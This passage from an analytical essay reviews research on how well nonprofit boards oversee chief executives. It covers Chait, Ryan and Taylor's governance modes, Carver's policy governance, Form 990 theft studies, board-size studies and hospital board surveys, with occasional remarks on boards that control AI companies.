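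Peppiatt's legal-services nonprofit is better evidence against the ignorance explanation, because most of its directors were lawyers, yet many took no part in evaluating the executive director. That is only one board, and researchers have not abandoned that explanation. Bernstein, Buse and Slatten (2015), in *Nonprofit Board Performance*, used BoardSource survey data to examine directors' understanding of their roles. Chief executives and chairs supplied the data, so it has the usual weaknesses of self-report.

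### Three reasons the job feels empty

The first reason is that preventing trouble is unrewarding. The law requires boards to hold the organisation accountable, so directors' job descriptions focus on minimum standards of behaviour. Chait, Ryan and Taylor compare directors to substitute teachers, who have to keep order but aren't expected to teach much. Few people find that job attractive, and it is hard to do well because keeping order is easier for a teacher who is actually teaching.

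A board also does some of its work just by existing. Donors, clients and job applicants can't judge a nonprofit by its profits, so they take a distinguished board as a sign of quality, even if the directors do little more than lend their names. An approaching board meeting forces managers to write a coherent account of what has happened, even if the directors then say nothing interesting about it. The management theorist Henry Mintzberg likened a corporate board to a bumblebee buzzing around the chief executive's head, which keeps the chief executive alert even if it flies at random. Having a board also means that someone is legally responsible for the organization. The board serves these functions more or less regardless of who the directors are.

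This helps to explain how an idle board can last. It also shows how a board could mislead outsiders, because a donor who sees a famous name on the letterhead may assume that person is checking on the organization. But the bumblebee comparison probably overstates what a board achieves without effort, because a chief executive who has watched the board approve every proposal for ten years has little reason to fear that it will intervene.

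The third reason is that important decisions are rare. A board may have to hire a chief executive, consider a merger or deal with a scandal, but it meets on schedule whether or not there is anything to decide. Staff then present routine matters as questions of strategy, and directors start to confuse meeting with governing. Fire crews make better use of quiet periods, spending them on training, maintenance, fire prevention and rest. Chait, Ryan and Taylor suggest that boards use their quiet periods to learn, by doing field work, meeting other boards and spending time with the people the organisation serves.

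This third reason is the least convincing for monitoring, because looking for fraud is regular work even though finding it is rare. Chait, Ryan and Taylor recommend learning, such as talking to clients, as preparation for decisions. This could help oversight more than they claim, because directors who talk to clients would depend less on the chief executive for information. Such learning would also be useful on a board that controls an AI company, if its largest decisions are also years apart.

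Chait, Ryan and Taylor also asked board members what the gravest consequence would be if the board did no business at all for two years. The answers they report are lost fundraising capacity, lost advice and lost contacts in the community. They point out that none of these is governing. No reported answer mentions a theft or a failing programme going unnoticed. The authors don't say how many people answered, so this is more of an anecdote than a survey, but it fits the chief executives' ratings of what boards do.

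### From disengagement to weak accountability

Chait, Ryan and Taylor argue that this lack of purpose weakens oversight. Society creates boards to ensure accountability, so it defines the job mainly as accountability. Directors don't find that purpose compelling, so they lose interest and become worse at ensuring accountability. "By asking for a little, we get even less," they write. They think a board whose job includes improving the organisation's performance will also be better at holding it to account.

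The argument's first step is easier to believe than its second, because people tend to neglect work they find pointless. But directors may also be disengaged because they are busy, or because nothing happens to them if they do the job badly.

The second step assumes that more engaged directors will monitor more. Ostrower's results for paid directors and for boards that recruit fundraisers give some reason to doubt this, since neither group's extra activity extended to monitoring programmes. Directors seem to put their energy into particular tasks, which may well be the ones they enjoy. This problem is easy to miss in the comparison with teaching, because a teacher keeps order while teaching, but a director can't read the audit report while discussing the organisation's future.

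A stronger sense of purpose could still improve the monitoring of programmes, even if it did not improve oversight of the accounts. The directors Miller studied paid less attention to progress on the mission than to familiar matters, and a director who cared more about the mission might start asking for evidence of progress.

### How managers took over the board's work

Chait, Ryan and Taylor also offer a historical explanation. Boards used to fill their quiet periods by helping to run the organisation, but as nonprofits hired professional managers, this came to count as meddling. The authors draw on the sociologist Harold Wilensky, who argued in 1964 that new professions pass their unwanted work to neighbouring occupations, as doctors did to nurses and nurses to aides. They think nonprofit managers treated boards more graciously by assigning them policy and strategy, although there is little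 evidence that boards influence these as much as managers do. Managers can hold up the official job description "like a restraining order" when a director strays into operations.

A board that never sees operations is poorly placed to monitor management, because it has little to compare with management's reports. Chait, Ryan and Taylor ask how a board can evaluate an organisation without some direct knowledge of it. They also note that the job description leaves directors two practical tasks, fundraising and representing the organisation. Both are useful, but managers could do them too, and both keep directors outside the organisation, where they can't interfere.

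O'Regan and Oster made a similar claim about fundraising, based on their New York data. Chait, Ryan and Taylor add no data here, but their version doesn't require anyone to intend to weaken oversight. A division of labour could spread because managers prefer it and directors don't mind.

The article gives no figures showing that boards monitored better when they were more involved in operations. Ostrower's comparison of boards with and without a paid chief executive comes closest to testing this. Boards without one did more to monitor programmes, as the displacement argument would predict, but less to oversee finances. Fewer than half of them actively monitored programmes. Professional managers may have displaced some monitoring, but boards without them don't necessarily do it.

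A strict division of roles can also cut off communication. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Mission Driven Governance* describes directors and executives so protective of their own responsibilities that they hardly talk to each other. It lists this among several reasons why organisations lose sight of their mission, a failure of governance it considers overlooked. Other reasons include the personal preferences of a top executive, a powerful director or a big donor. These would be hard to fix by making the job more interesting, since a powerful director who pushes personal preferences is already engaged.

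### Three modes of governing

In the book, Chait, Ryan and Taylor propose that boards work in three modes. In the fiduciary mode, the board keeps the organisation lawful, solvent and faithful to its mission. Its tasks include reviewing and approving budgets, according to BoardSource's *Using Generative Governance Principles for Better Boardroom Conversations*. In the strategic mode, the board works with management to set priorities and allocate resources. In the generative mode, directors and executives work together to frame problems and make sense of ambiguous situations before there is a plan to approve.

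If a food bank's queues are getting longer, a board in the fiduciary mode asks whether the food and money are accounted for. In the strategic mode, it considers whether to open a second warehouse. In the generative mode, it might ask whether people are short of food or short of money after paying rent, and therefore whether a food bank is the right answer.

Chait, Ryan and Taylor want boards to keep the fiduciary mode. An article on their book, reproduced in SPARC BC's *Governance as Leadership* (2020), calls it the "bedrock of governance", without which governance would have no legitimacy. But most boards already know the first two modes, and Bridgespan's *Governance as Leadership*, an interview with Ryan, explains that the three see the generative mode as a board's main opportunity to add something unique. The book's chapter headings, as listed by the bookseller TextbookRush, include ways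 the generative mode can go wrong, such as executives displacing the trustees or both groups disengaging.

In *Governance as Leadership*, a review published by In Trust, a former seminary president recognised the pattern from his two decades in office. He had first assumed that a board was mainly a fiduciary body whose members should also give money. When the seminary began long-range planning, the board's main role was to hear the plans, "baptize them" and send the staff to carry them out. By his account, a board can move into strategy and still mostly approve what management brings to it.

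No published study seems to have measured whether boards that govern in the generative mode monitor better. There are theoretical reasons to expect both benefits and drawbacks. A board that joins the discussion before a proposal is finished can influence the proposal while it is still easy to change.

But framing problems together with the executives makes directors partly responsible for what follows, which weakens the separation that Fama and Jensen argued for. If directors helped conclude that the food bank should become a housing charity, they will probably find it harder to admit two years later that the change has failed, and they may be more reluctant to blame the chief executive for it.

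Metelsky's 2017 dissertation, *Towards a Critical Social Theory of the Paradoxical Role*, uses case data from two human-services nonprofits, along with other texts, to build a theory of how directors' relationships affect generative governance. Chait, Ryan and Taylor had suggested that these relationships help. Metelsky also found benefits, but concluded that the same relationships can exclude or marginalise people from different backgrounds. She did not study monitoring, but her conclusion fits Ostrower's finding that boards which recruited friends and acquaintances were less active in nearly every role. A close group may discuss ideas freely and still leave out the person most likely to say that something is wrong.

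For oversight, the generative mode may be most useful in deciding what to check. The OpenAI Foundation's board, for example, can't monitor progress on its broad mission until it has done the generative work of deciding what evidence would count as failure. Someone must then collect that evidence and act on it, which the generative mode doesn't guarantee.

### Training boards

Many boards have tried training or other deliberate reforms. In a 1998 study by Brudney and Murray, 72 percent of the chief executives of 851 Canadian nonprofits said their board had intentionally tried to change in the past three years. Confusion about roles was one of the main reasons. These chief executives were more likely than the others to think their board had become more effective, and 56 percent said all the changes had lasted. But people who have put a board through a reform may want to believe it worked, and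 boards with more serious problems found them harder to solve.

Thomas Holland and Douglas Jackson used a stronger design in a study also published in 1998. Nobbie (2001) reports in *Testing the Implementation, Board Performance and Organizational Effectiveness* that they followed 24 nonprofits over three years. Researchers worked intensively with ten of the boards as coaches, teachers and consultants, while the other 14 served as a matched comparison group and received no help. Directors in both groups filled in the same questionnaire before and after the coaching period, so Holland and Jackson could compare how much each group had changed.

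The coached boards made statistically significant gains in their overall scores. They improved most in the areas the coaching targeted, and the pattern was similar across types of organisation. Nobbie's account gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show whether the gains were large enough to matter in practice.

A bigger limitation is what the questionnaire measured. Jackson and Holland (1998), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Nonprofit Boards*, tested it on 623 board members from 34 nonprofits. It covers 65 practices and gives scores for six kinds of competence: contextual, educational, interpersonal, analytical, political and strategic. None of the six is monitoring, though some of the practices may bear on it. Directors also scored their own boards. After a long period of coaching, they would know which answers described a good board, and that very likely affected the answers they gave.

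The boards improved most in educational competence, which is, broadly, whether directors learn about the organisation and their own role. So training probably helps with the problem that 19 of the 28 consultants described. But the study can't show whether directors who understood their role better then checked management more, which is where Chait, Ryan and Taylor disagree with the trainers.

Some boards seem to have changed their behavior as well as their scores. Newswise (1997), a release about Holland's work, describes a board that had met only once a year. It became involved in active planning, introduced term limits based on performance and began recruiting members to fill gaps in its abilities. These changes are observable, but they come from a promotional account of a single board, which had a lot of room to improve because it had met so rarely.

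*The Governance Self-Assessment Checklist* (Gill, Flynn and Reissing, 2005), a later questionnaire, covers monitoring directly, with one scale for how carefully the board monitors information and results and another for how closely it scrutinises finances. Gill, Flynn and Reissing tested it on 281 board members and 31 executive directors from 32 Canadian nonprofits. A trial like Holland and Jackson's could use it to see whether training improves monitoring. The answers would still be self-reported, so the researchers would also need minutes or observers to find out whether the directors had asked for anything they hadn't before.

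### Carver's policy governance

John Carver, whose 1991 book Armstrong and Savoie compared with *Governance as Leadership*, gave boards much more detailed instructions. Under his policy governance model, the board writes down the organisation's "ends", meaning what benefits it should produce, for whom and at what cost. It also lists what the chief executive may not do, starting with anything illegal, immoral or unethical. The chief executive may choose any means within these limits. The board speaks to the chief executive with one voice and judges performance only against its written policies.

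In theory, Carver's model addresses some of the weaknesses that other researchers found. Its boards have to state in advance what they want, unlike many of the boards in Larcker and Meehan's survey. The model also gives directors a clear purpose without bringing them back into daily management.

Nobbie tested the model on 32 organisations in the United States and Canada whose boards said they used it. For comparison, she surveyed chief executives from 309 randomly selected nonprofits and from 26 that had received conventional board training from the National Center for Nonprofit Boards, later renamed BoardSource. The 32 organisations had volunteered, many of them after reading Carver's newsletter or attending his courses. Nobbie surveyed them only after they had adopted the model, so she relied on respondents' memories of what their boards had been like before.

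The policy governance organisations did better than the random sample on two measures. Their chief executives reported more improvement over five years in meeting the organisation's goals, and they were more satisfied with their jobs. Nobbie reports test statistics (F) instead of effect sizes, but for a comparison of two groups one can be converted into the other:

d = √(F × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of organisations. With 32 and 309 organisations, her F of 5.295 for improvement in meeting goals gives a d of about 0.43, and her F of 3.973 for job satisfaction gives about 0.37. These figures are approximate because not everyone may have answered each question. A d of 0.43 would put the average policy governance organisation ahead of about two-thirds of the random sample, instead of half. That difference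 is moderate, but it is based on chief executives' opinions. The groups did not differ significantly in how the ratio of revenue to spending had changed between 1995 and 1999, which was the only measure that was not an opinion.

The policy governance organisations did not differ significantly from the 26 with conventional training on any of the measures. Nobbie suggests that applying some model faithfully may matter more than which one a board picks. That could be right, but the study can't rule out a real difference, because groups of 32 and 26 are only large enough to reliably detect an effect of at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

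Chief executives who worked under policy governance boards rated them above 4 on a five-point scale for staying out of daily management and for leaving the chief executive free to interpret the board's policies. They gave the two lowest ratings to the boards' assessment of the organisation's performance, at 3.31, and of their own performance, at 2.93. In another study, consultants who taught policy governance rated monitoring against the board's criteria as one of the hardest parts to understand and carry out.

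So these boards seem to have been better at giving chief executives the freedom Carver promised than at doing the checking that was supposed to go with it. Nobbie wonders whether the chief executives were failing to supply adequate information or the boards were failing to act on it. One school board member in her survey complained that the chief executive had "taken advantage of us not thinking of every limitation" and made major decisions without telling the board. The design creates that risk, because a list of prohibitions covers only the dangers directors have thought of, and directors who stay out of operations will have trouble thinking of new ones.

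These results give some support to Chait, Ryan and Taylor's argument. The boards had bought books, attended courses and written policies about what they wanted, and monitoring was still among the things they did worst. But the results don't show that a lack of purpose was the cause, because directors may also have lacked independent information or the expertise to interpret it.

### Karnofsky's narrower job for boards

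A 2011 overview in Nonprofit Quarterly warned that too many people in the sector still based their understanding of boards on anecdote and conventional wisdom. The best-known essay on boards from AI philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky's *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*, is also based on experience rather than systematic research. Karnofsky sat on five boards when he wrote it, including that of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. He says more than half of his views come from dealing with the boards of organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. He also warns readers not to assume a complaint is about their own organisation, because each one is about at least three.

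That is wide experience, but it is from a grantmaker's point of view. A grantmaker probably sees a board most closely when its organisation is applying for money or in trouble, and the organisations his employer funded are not a cross-section of American charities.

Karnofsky's main point is that boards have great power, but their members give them little time, have unclear responsibilities and answer to nobody. Like Chait, Ryan and Taylor, he describes capable people who are unsure what they should be doing between crises. Chait, Ryan and Taylor's remedy is to broaden the job so that it becomes meaningful. Karnofsky instead thinks the board's main function is governance in the narrow sense of acting as a check, according to *How to Structure a Non Profit Board*, a collection of advice for new organisations.

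Karnofsky's narrower job has an advantage for oversight, because many chairs already see themselves more as the chief executive's partner than as a supervisor, and a broader job could easily strengthen that view. But the narrower job brings back the substitute teacher's problem. A director who serves only as a check may have nothing interesting to do for years and may have stopped paying attention by the time the check is needed.

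One commenter on the essay *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* objected that the board isn't the only check on a chief executive, because large funders of small organisations have enormous power and often investigate thoroughly. The commenter also argued that many organisations begin as one person's mission and would probably die without that person. On this view, replacing the founder may not be realistic, and the board's real job is to close the organisation in an orderly way when its donors would want that. The point about funders is reasonable for small charities, but funders are a weak check on an organisation rich enough not to need them.

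Karnofsky had no experience of for-profit boards when he wrote *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*, and he guesses there that roughly half of what he says would apply to them. A nonprofit board that controls a company has to do the work of both kinds of board, and he doesn't claim to know how the two combine.

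## Studies that compare boards with measured results

Most of the evidence so far comes from people's opinions of boards or from researchers who watched directors at work, so it can't show whether organisations with more watchful boards get better results. To test that, researchers need measured results. They have found these mainly in Form 990, where charities have to report serious thefts, and in hospital quality scores, which outsiders calculate and publish.

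The studies of theft bear on the common view that boards fail because they lack the right procedures. Peppiatt reports that after the New York scandals of 2013, the head of the Jewish Funders Network said nobody on the boards involved had acted out of bad will, but that they "simply didn't have the mechanisms in place" for better governance. If that is right, charities with such mechanisms, like audits and conflict-of-interest policies, should lose less money to theft.

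### Thefts reported on Form 990

Since 2008, charities have had to report to the IRS any significant "diversion" of assets (theft or other unauthorised use) that they discovered during the year. A diversion is significant if it exceeds $250,000, 5 percent of the charity's gross receipts or 5 percent of its total assets. *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations* (Harris, Petrovits and Yetman, 2015) used these reports to test whether charities with stronger governance had fewer diversions.

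The study began with 1,177 reports that The Washington Post had collected for 2008 to 2012, and excluded those from organisations other than public charities. The explanations attached to the reports showed that nothing was missing in 53 cases, usually because the charity had sold or transferred property to another charity and ticked the wrong box. The final sample was 764 reports from 682 charities. Half of the reports identified an insider as the culprit, 12 percent identified an outsider, and the rest identified nobody. Only 319 gave the amount lost, which averaged $1.5 million.

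Harris and colleagues paired each report of a diversion with a filing from the same year by a charity that worked in the same field, had similar total expenses and had reported no diversion. The table compares the two groups on eleven features of governance. The last column gives the result of a regression that included all eleven and controlled for the charity's age, growth, size, share of spending on programmes and number of revenue sources.

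| Feature | Charities reporting a diversion | Matched charities | Linked to fewer diversions in the full model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | 52% | 67% | Yes |
| Audit committee | 51% | 64% | No |
| Board received Form 990 before filing | 73% | 80% | Yes |
| Written conflict-of-interest policy | 66% | 76% | Yes |
| Whistleblower policy | 45% | 53% | No |
| No family or business ties among key people | 77% | 81% | No |
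| Average share of independent directors | 81% | 84% | No |
| Management kept in-house | 86% | 92% | Yes |
| Municipal bond debt | 6% | 10% | Yes |
| Government grants | 46% | 33% | Yes |
| Donations restricted to a purpose | 40% | 51% | Yes |

According to Harris and colleagues, an audit and in-house management each went with about a 35 percent lower likelihood of a diversion, and municipal bond debt and government grants each went with a 38 percent lower likelihood. These percentages are the regression coefficients read directly as percentages, which isn't quite how such a model works. The tables describe a logistic regression, in which a coefficient b multiplies the odds of the outcome by e^b. The coefficient for an audit is −0.350, so:

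e^(−0.350) ≈ 0.70

The odds of a reported diversion were therefore about 30 percent lower for audited charities and, by the same conversion, about 32 percent lower for charities with municipal bonds. The paper's introduction calls the model a probit, which would need a different conversion. The differences are moderate, and many audited charities still had thefts.

The result for government grants is more fragile than it looks. In the raw figures, charities with diversions were more likely to have government grants. This association reversed only after Harris and colleagues controlled for complexity, which they measured by the number of revenue sources a charity had. Government grants count as one of those sources, so the two measures overlap heavily. In effect, the model compares a charity funded by donations and grants with one funded by, for example, donations and fees. That comparison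 may be informative, but it is narrower than the headline figure suggests.

Some of the other results are also hard to interpret. Harris and colleagues describe one feature as the board's review of Form 990, but they measure only whether directors received the form before the charity filed it, and some directors may never have opened it. Most charities that had an audit committee also had an audit, so it is hard to separate their effects. At more than half of the charities in each group, every director was independent, so there is little variation for testing whether independence matters.

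Some evidence suggests that oversight mechanisms, especially outside audits, help against theft, but theft is only one of the things a board is supposed to catch.

### Why well-run charities may have more policies

Suppose a charity hires a careful finance director. She arranges an audit, drafts a conflict-of-interest policy and makes sure no one person can both approve and send a payment. Thefts fall, perhaps entirely because of the payment rule. A researcher who sees only Form 990 would find that the audit and the policy were associated with fewer thefts, and might recommend them to a charity where they would do little good. The board may have contributed only by hiring her, or may have had no part in the improvement.

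Debt is similarly hard to interpret. Harris and colleagues expected it to reduce theft because bond investors have reason, and often a legal right, to monitor borrowers. But investors also avoid lending to charities with messy accounts, so bond debt could be a sign that a charity already had good controls.

Matching charities by size and field doesn't remove these differences in competence. Harris and colleagues claim only an association, not causation, and they note that managers may report policies that exist just for show. Ostrower's survey supports that concern, since many large charities had a conflict-of-interest policy but did not have their other directors approve deals in advance.

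Other errors would make good governance look less useful than it is. A charity that never checks its accounts may never discover a theft, and would then be counted among the charities that had none. Some charities also discover a theft and fail to report it, as happened in about 10 percent of the cases in an earlier study of news articles. And because charities report their policies in the same year's filing as the theft, one that adopted a policy in response to a theft could appear to have had it all along. These errors and the selection problem bias the estimate in opposite directions, so the true effect of an audit could be larger or smaller than 30 percent.

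An earlier study found much less. Holtfreter examined 128 frauds that fraud examiners had described in surveys, and asked which features of the victim organisation were associated with the size of the loss. According to Harris and colleagues, larger organisations tended to lose less. Of the four governance measures Holtfreter considered, which included audits, only an anonymous hotline was consistently associated with smaller losses. The two studies are compatible, since an audit might deter some people from stealing without limiting how much others take. The hotline result makes sense if tips are the most common way of detecting fraud, as Harris and colleagues report. But in their own study a whistleblower policy made no significant difference once they accounted for the other features, perhaps because an organisation can have a written policy without anyone handling the reports.

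### State law and outside auditors

States differ in how strictly they regulate charities, and strict regulation could lead to both more audits and less theft. Harris and colleagues checked for this by adding state fixed effects, so that the model compared charities only with others in the same state. Their main results held, so differences in state law don't explain why audited charities reported fewer diversions.

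This doesn't show whether strict state oversight itself prevents theft. Adding the state terms raised pseudo R², a standard measure of how well a model fits the data, from 0.11 to 0.16. Some of that increase is automatic, because adding dozens of terms nearly always improves a model's fit. The rest could mean that some states have less theft, or only that charities in some states are more honest about reporting it. To separate these explanations, a researcher could follow charities in one state before and after it tightened its law, and compare them with charities in states that did not change theirs.

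A randomised trial deals better with the selection problem, because well-run organisations can't choose the oversight themselves. *The Governance of Nonprofits and Their Social Impact* (Fangwa, Flammer and colleagues, 2024) reports one from the Democratic Republic of Congo. Some health centres in a programme were randomly chosen to receive what the researchers call a governance treatment, which combined payments for good performance with auditing and feedback. These centres became more efficient and their health outcomes improved. Centres that received only funding grew larger, but neither their efficiency nor their health outcomes improved.

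This trial is the strongest evidence here that supervision can improve results and that money is no substitute for it. But the auditing was part of an outside programme, so the trial isn't evidence about boards. It also tested the auditing together with the payments, so the payments may have caused the improvement. And a small clinic in Congo differs in nearly every way from a rich American nonprofit. Still, the trial suggests that the link between governance and results in the American data may not be entirely due to good organisations adopting good policies.

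### Larger boards and faster growth

Researchers have also used Form 990 to study board size. As Ruvinksy explains, people often criticise large corporate boards for encouraging free-riding, because each director can leave the hard questions to somebody else. One would expect volunteers on a large nonprofit board to be at least as tempted to do this.

Aggarwal, Evans and Nanda (2012), in *Nonprofit boards*, found that larger boards went with more programmes, higher programme spending and better fundraising, as well as lower commercial revenue and a weaker link between the chief executive's pay and performance. Their explanation has little to do with monitoring. They assume that a nonprofit gives someone a seat in exchange for something it can't simply buy. For example, a museum might want a benefactor's network of rich friends, and the benefactor might want the museum to show more of the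 art he likes.

An earlier draft, Aggarwal, Evans and Nanda (2006), in *Access, Board Size, and Incentives in Non-Profit Firms*, sets this out as a model. A founder starts out alone and can invite others to join, each of whom brings an asset worth A. On a board with N members, the payoffs are:

Founder: z(N) + (N − 1) × A

Each new director: z(N) − A

z(N) is what a member gains by having the manager work on the goal that member cares about. Each new director brings the founder another A but also gives the manager one more goal to serve, so z(N) falls for every member. The board stops growing when the next candidate would gain less from the seat than the asset is worth to them. In the museum, the tenth benefactor might take his friends to a smaller museum because the nine others each have a favourite period of art.

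The model also predicts that a board with many goals will tie less of the manager's pay to any one of them, because a large bonus for one goal would lead the manager to neglect the others. A board might therefore fail to reward or punish a chief executive because its directors want different things, not because they are lazy or deferential. In their summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Nonprofit Boards* (2011), the three researchers say that control rights let directors use the organisation to pursue their own objectives.

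The draft tests these predictions on 24,027 nonprofits from 1998 to 2000. The average board had 15 members and the median had 11. Among organisations in the same field with similar assets, each additional programme was associated with about 0.93 more directors, close to the one-for-one relationship the model assumes. At nonprofits with larger boards, the chief executive's pay rose less when revenue and programme spending grew.

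These findings have other possible explanations. A weak link between pay and performance could equally be a sign of inattention, since a board that doesn't know how well its chief executive is doing can't reward good performance. Organisations that are growing for some other reason may add both programmes and directors. Aggarwal and colleagues concede that causality here is "virtually impossible to unambiguously establish".

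To measure how pay changed, they removed every organisation that changed its chief executive during the three years. This is reasonable for a study of pay, but it also limits what the sample can show about oversight, because it excludes every board that dismissed its chief executive in those years, and dismissal is the most forceful action a board can take.

Two other studies suggest that the benefits of size have limits. The College of Nurses of Ontario's *Governance Literature Review* (2016) summarises a study of American community development loan funds, which lend in poor neighbourhoods. The funds' efficiency improved with board size up to 13 members. The Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *Does Board Size Matter?* (2023) reports that a study of German companies found "robust evidence" that forcing a company to have a large board harms it. The researchers warn that ordinary correlations between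 board size and performance are hard to interpret, because companies choose their board size and that choice is probably correlated with other things that affect performance.

The German result doesn't refute Aggarwal and colleagues, because a nonprofit that adds a director for the donors she brings is in a different position from a company that has to fill extra seats. But the German result is a reason not to treat the nonprofit correlation as advice to enlarge the board.

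In *Business Executives on Nonprofit Boards* (2026), Wang and Elfenbein used a better design to study whether it matters who joins a board. They followed 5,442 nonprofits that appointed a business executive after at least two years without one, and compared them with similar nonprofits whose new directors that year included no business executives. This makes it less likely that the results simply reflect the arrival of someone new.

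After the appointment, contributions rose by about 12 percent relative to the comparison group. Cash holdings, programme spending and the pay of top executives also rose. Pay may have risen because the directors had become more generous with the charity's money, or because a larger organisation needed to pay more. The appointment may not have caused the extra contributions either, since a charity planning a big fundraising campaign might recruit a business executive to help with it and would have raised more money anyway.

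These studies mostly measure money, which nonprofits record carefully and which boards spend much of their effort raising. Like the surveys, they find that well-connected directors help to raise it. They provide almost no evidence on whether anyone was checking the chief executive, and a board could not have learned from growth or a large bank balance that its programmes were hurting someone.

### Hospital boards and the quality of care

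Hospitals are a better test of that because they are probably the closest to an AI company of the nonprofits whose boards researchers have studied. Many are large, their work is hard for a layperson to judge, and their mistakes can kill people. Like other charities, many nonprofit hospitals also have part-time directors overseeing a full-time chief executive.

Jha and Epstein (2010) surveyed board chairs of nonprofit acute-care hospitals in the United States for *Hospital governance and the quality of care*. They approached 1,000 chairs and 722 responded, according to *When quality matters to boards, hospitals do better* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2009). Most surveys of boards have a much lower response rate.

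Fewer than half of the chairs put quality of care among their board's top two priorities. They chose from six options, which HealthLeaders lists as quality, financial performance, operations, business strategy, patient satisfaction and community benefit. Random choices would have included quality a third of the time, so "fewer than half" isn't far above chance. O'Reilly (2009) reported that 44 percent of chairs said quality was one of their board's two main criteria for judging the chief executive. Few chairs said their board had any training in quality of care.

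These boards' priorities are partly defensible. A hospital that runs out of money can't treat anyone, and a chair who ranks finances first may be worried about that. Doctors also check each other's work, so a board might reasonably leave clinical matters to them. Still, the criteria for judging the chief executive differ from a general list of worries, because they show what the board will hold against the chief executive. A chief executive judged on finances and growth has less reason to spend money on preventing infections, even if every director would say that patients come first.

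Hospitals whose board chairs ranked quality as a high priority did better on the measures of the Hospital Quality Alliance, a national programme for reporting hospital performance. Jha and Epstein also found large differences between what boards did at high-performing and low-performing hospitals. Epstein told O'Reilly that performance was closely associated with how much attention boards paid to quality and with whether they thought they could affect it.

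As with the charities' policies, the causation could go either way. A board that cares about quality may demand improvements and get them. But managers of a hospital with good scores will also be happy to show them to directors, who then spend more time on quality and rank it higher. A struggling hospital may have both bad scores and a board preoccupied with debt. The surveys were taken at one point in time, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

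*Getting the Board on Board*, an earlier study, interviewed board chairs and chief executives at a convenience sample of 30 hospitals in 14 states. Both groups knew remarkably little about the Institute of Medicine's landmark reports on quality, including *To Err Is Human*, which in 1999 set off a national debate about deaths from medical errors. But they were well aware of the quality information published about hospitals. Perhaps boards pay attention to a problem once outsiders can see it. With only 30 hospitals, that is a guess, but it fits the theft study, in which some of the clearest differences involved people outside the charity checking its books.

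### What chairs believed about their own hospitals

Researchers can also compare what a hospital's chair says about the quality of its care with the hospital's scores. The general surveys of nonprofits did not allow this test, because nobody can check a chair's claim to BoardSource that a board is good at oversight.

Jha later surveyed chairs of English hospitals, receiving answers from 132 out of 171, and compared them with the American chairs. Chairs in both countries tended to "greatly overestimate" the quality of their hospitals. This is more worrying than the low ranking of quality, because a chair who wrongly believes the hospital is doing well has no reason to raise the problem with the chief executive, as a chair who knew about it might.

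Hospital chairs had national scores available and still misjudged their own hospitals, mostly by rating them too highly. This is a reason to distrust the favourable ratings in surveys of other nonprofits. The chair of a housing charity, for example, usually has no comparable scores. Such chairs are unlikely to be more accurate, though they may underrate different things.

The chairs of English hospital boards had more expertise in quality than their American counterparts and spent a larger share of their time on it. Yet they also overestimated their hospitals' performance, and the link between a board's engagement with quality and its hospital's performance was generally weaker in England. This casts doubt on the idea that more time and training would solve the problem. The weaker link may have other explanations. For instance, English boards may all have been fairly engaged, which would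 leave less variation to detect, or 132 hospitals may have been too few. But spending time on a subject evidently doesn't guarantee an accurate picture of it. In the English infection-control meetings that Freeman and colleagues observed, boards had the right figures and mostly explained them away.

Tsai, Jha and colleagues (2015), in *Hospital Board and Management Practices are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance*, used surveys from both countries to study boards and managers together. Board practices and management practices were each strongly related to hospitals' performance on measures of clinical quality. Including managers matters because directors don't treat patients, so any effect a board has on infections must come through managers who set targets and follow them up.

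But this also makes it harder to tell how much the board itself contributes. Good managers may produce both good care and clear reports, and a board that receives clear reports will look engaged. The most useful follow-up to Tsai and colleagues' study would examine what happens when a hospital changes its board's practices but keeps its managers.

### Is the weakness peculiar to nonprofits?

The English hospitals are public bodies, so the nonprofit form alone can't explain the chairs' overconfidence. A lack of interest in the subject doesn't seem to explain it either. In both countries, though, board members are part-time and learn most of what they know from the people they supervise.

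For-profit hospitals would be a useful comparison because they do the same work as nonprofit ones but have owners who can sell their shares. Jha and Epstein surveyed only nonprofit hospitals, so their results can't show whether for-profit chairs would have given quality a higher priority. Comparing patients' death rates at the two kinds of hospital wouldn't show this either, because the hospitals also differ in location, patients and services, any of which could explain a difference in deaths. A fair test would ask chairs of both kinds of hospital the same questions and check their answers against the same scores.

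*Are Boards Designed to Fail?* (2016), by Boivie and colleagues, reviews studies of corporate boards and argues that effective monitoring is often implausible because of the information directors have to handle. They must obtain the relevant facts, understand them and share what they know with each other. But most outside directors have demanding jobs elsewhere, the board meets only occasionally, and a large company produces far more information than such a group can absorb. These problems don't depend on whether the company has shareholders, which suggests a general weakness of part-time boards.

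The argument may be too pessimistic. A board doesn't need to absorb everything, only to notice the few things that could ruin the organisation. The boards that Veltrop and colleagues filmed were also all part-time, yet they differed a good deal in how well they questioned the chief executive. Still, Boivie and colleagues give good reason to doubt that nonprofit boards would monitor well just by copying corporate ones.

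If both kinds of board monitor weakly, a lapse will probably last longer at a nonprofit, which has no shareholders to step in. A nonprofit that controls a large technical company may have the weaknesses of both, with more information than part-time directors can handle and fewer outsiders able to overrule them. How true this is depends on the company's other investors and their rights.

### Who decides whether a board is effective?

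Robert Herman and David Renz raised a more basic objection to this kind of research. They asked directors, managers, funders and other groups connected with the same nonprofits how effective the organisations were, and found that the groups often disagreed. They argued from this that effectiveness is partly a social construction. In their view, no single fact settles how well a nonprofit or its board is doing, and each person's judgement depends on what they want from the nonprofit.

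In a 2005 study of boards and organisational performance, Brown found that organisations judged to be performing well also tended to have highly rated boards. This could mean that good boards produce good organisations, or only that people who are proud of an organisation also rate its board highly. Brown also found that boards contributed more to strategy at organisations with stronger finances. That finding is a little more solid because financial results don't depend on anyone's opinion.

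The objection is weaker against studies that measured results. Whether a charity lost $300,000 to its bookkeeper doesn't depend on what its funders think of the board. Hospital scores involve more judgment, about which treatments to count and how to adjust for sicker patients, but a chair who calls a low-scoring hospital excellent is more likely to be mistaken than to have a different view of what good medicine is.

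Herman and Renz are hard to answer on the choice of what to measure. Harris and colleagues counted thefts, Aggarwal and colleagues looked at revenue, and the hospital researchers used measures of care. A board could do well on any one of these and badly on the others. Most of the chairs Jha and Epstein surveyed would presumably have defended putting finances or strategy ahead of quality. For an organisation with a mission as broad as benefiting all of humanity, people would disagree about what to measure well before anyone collected data.

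## Official inquiries into failed oversight

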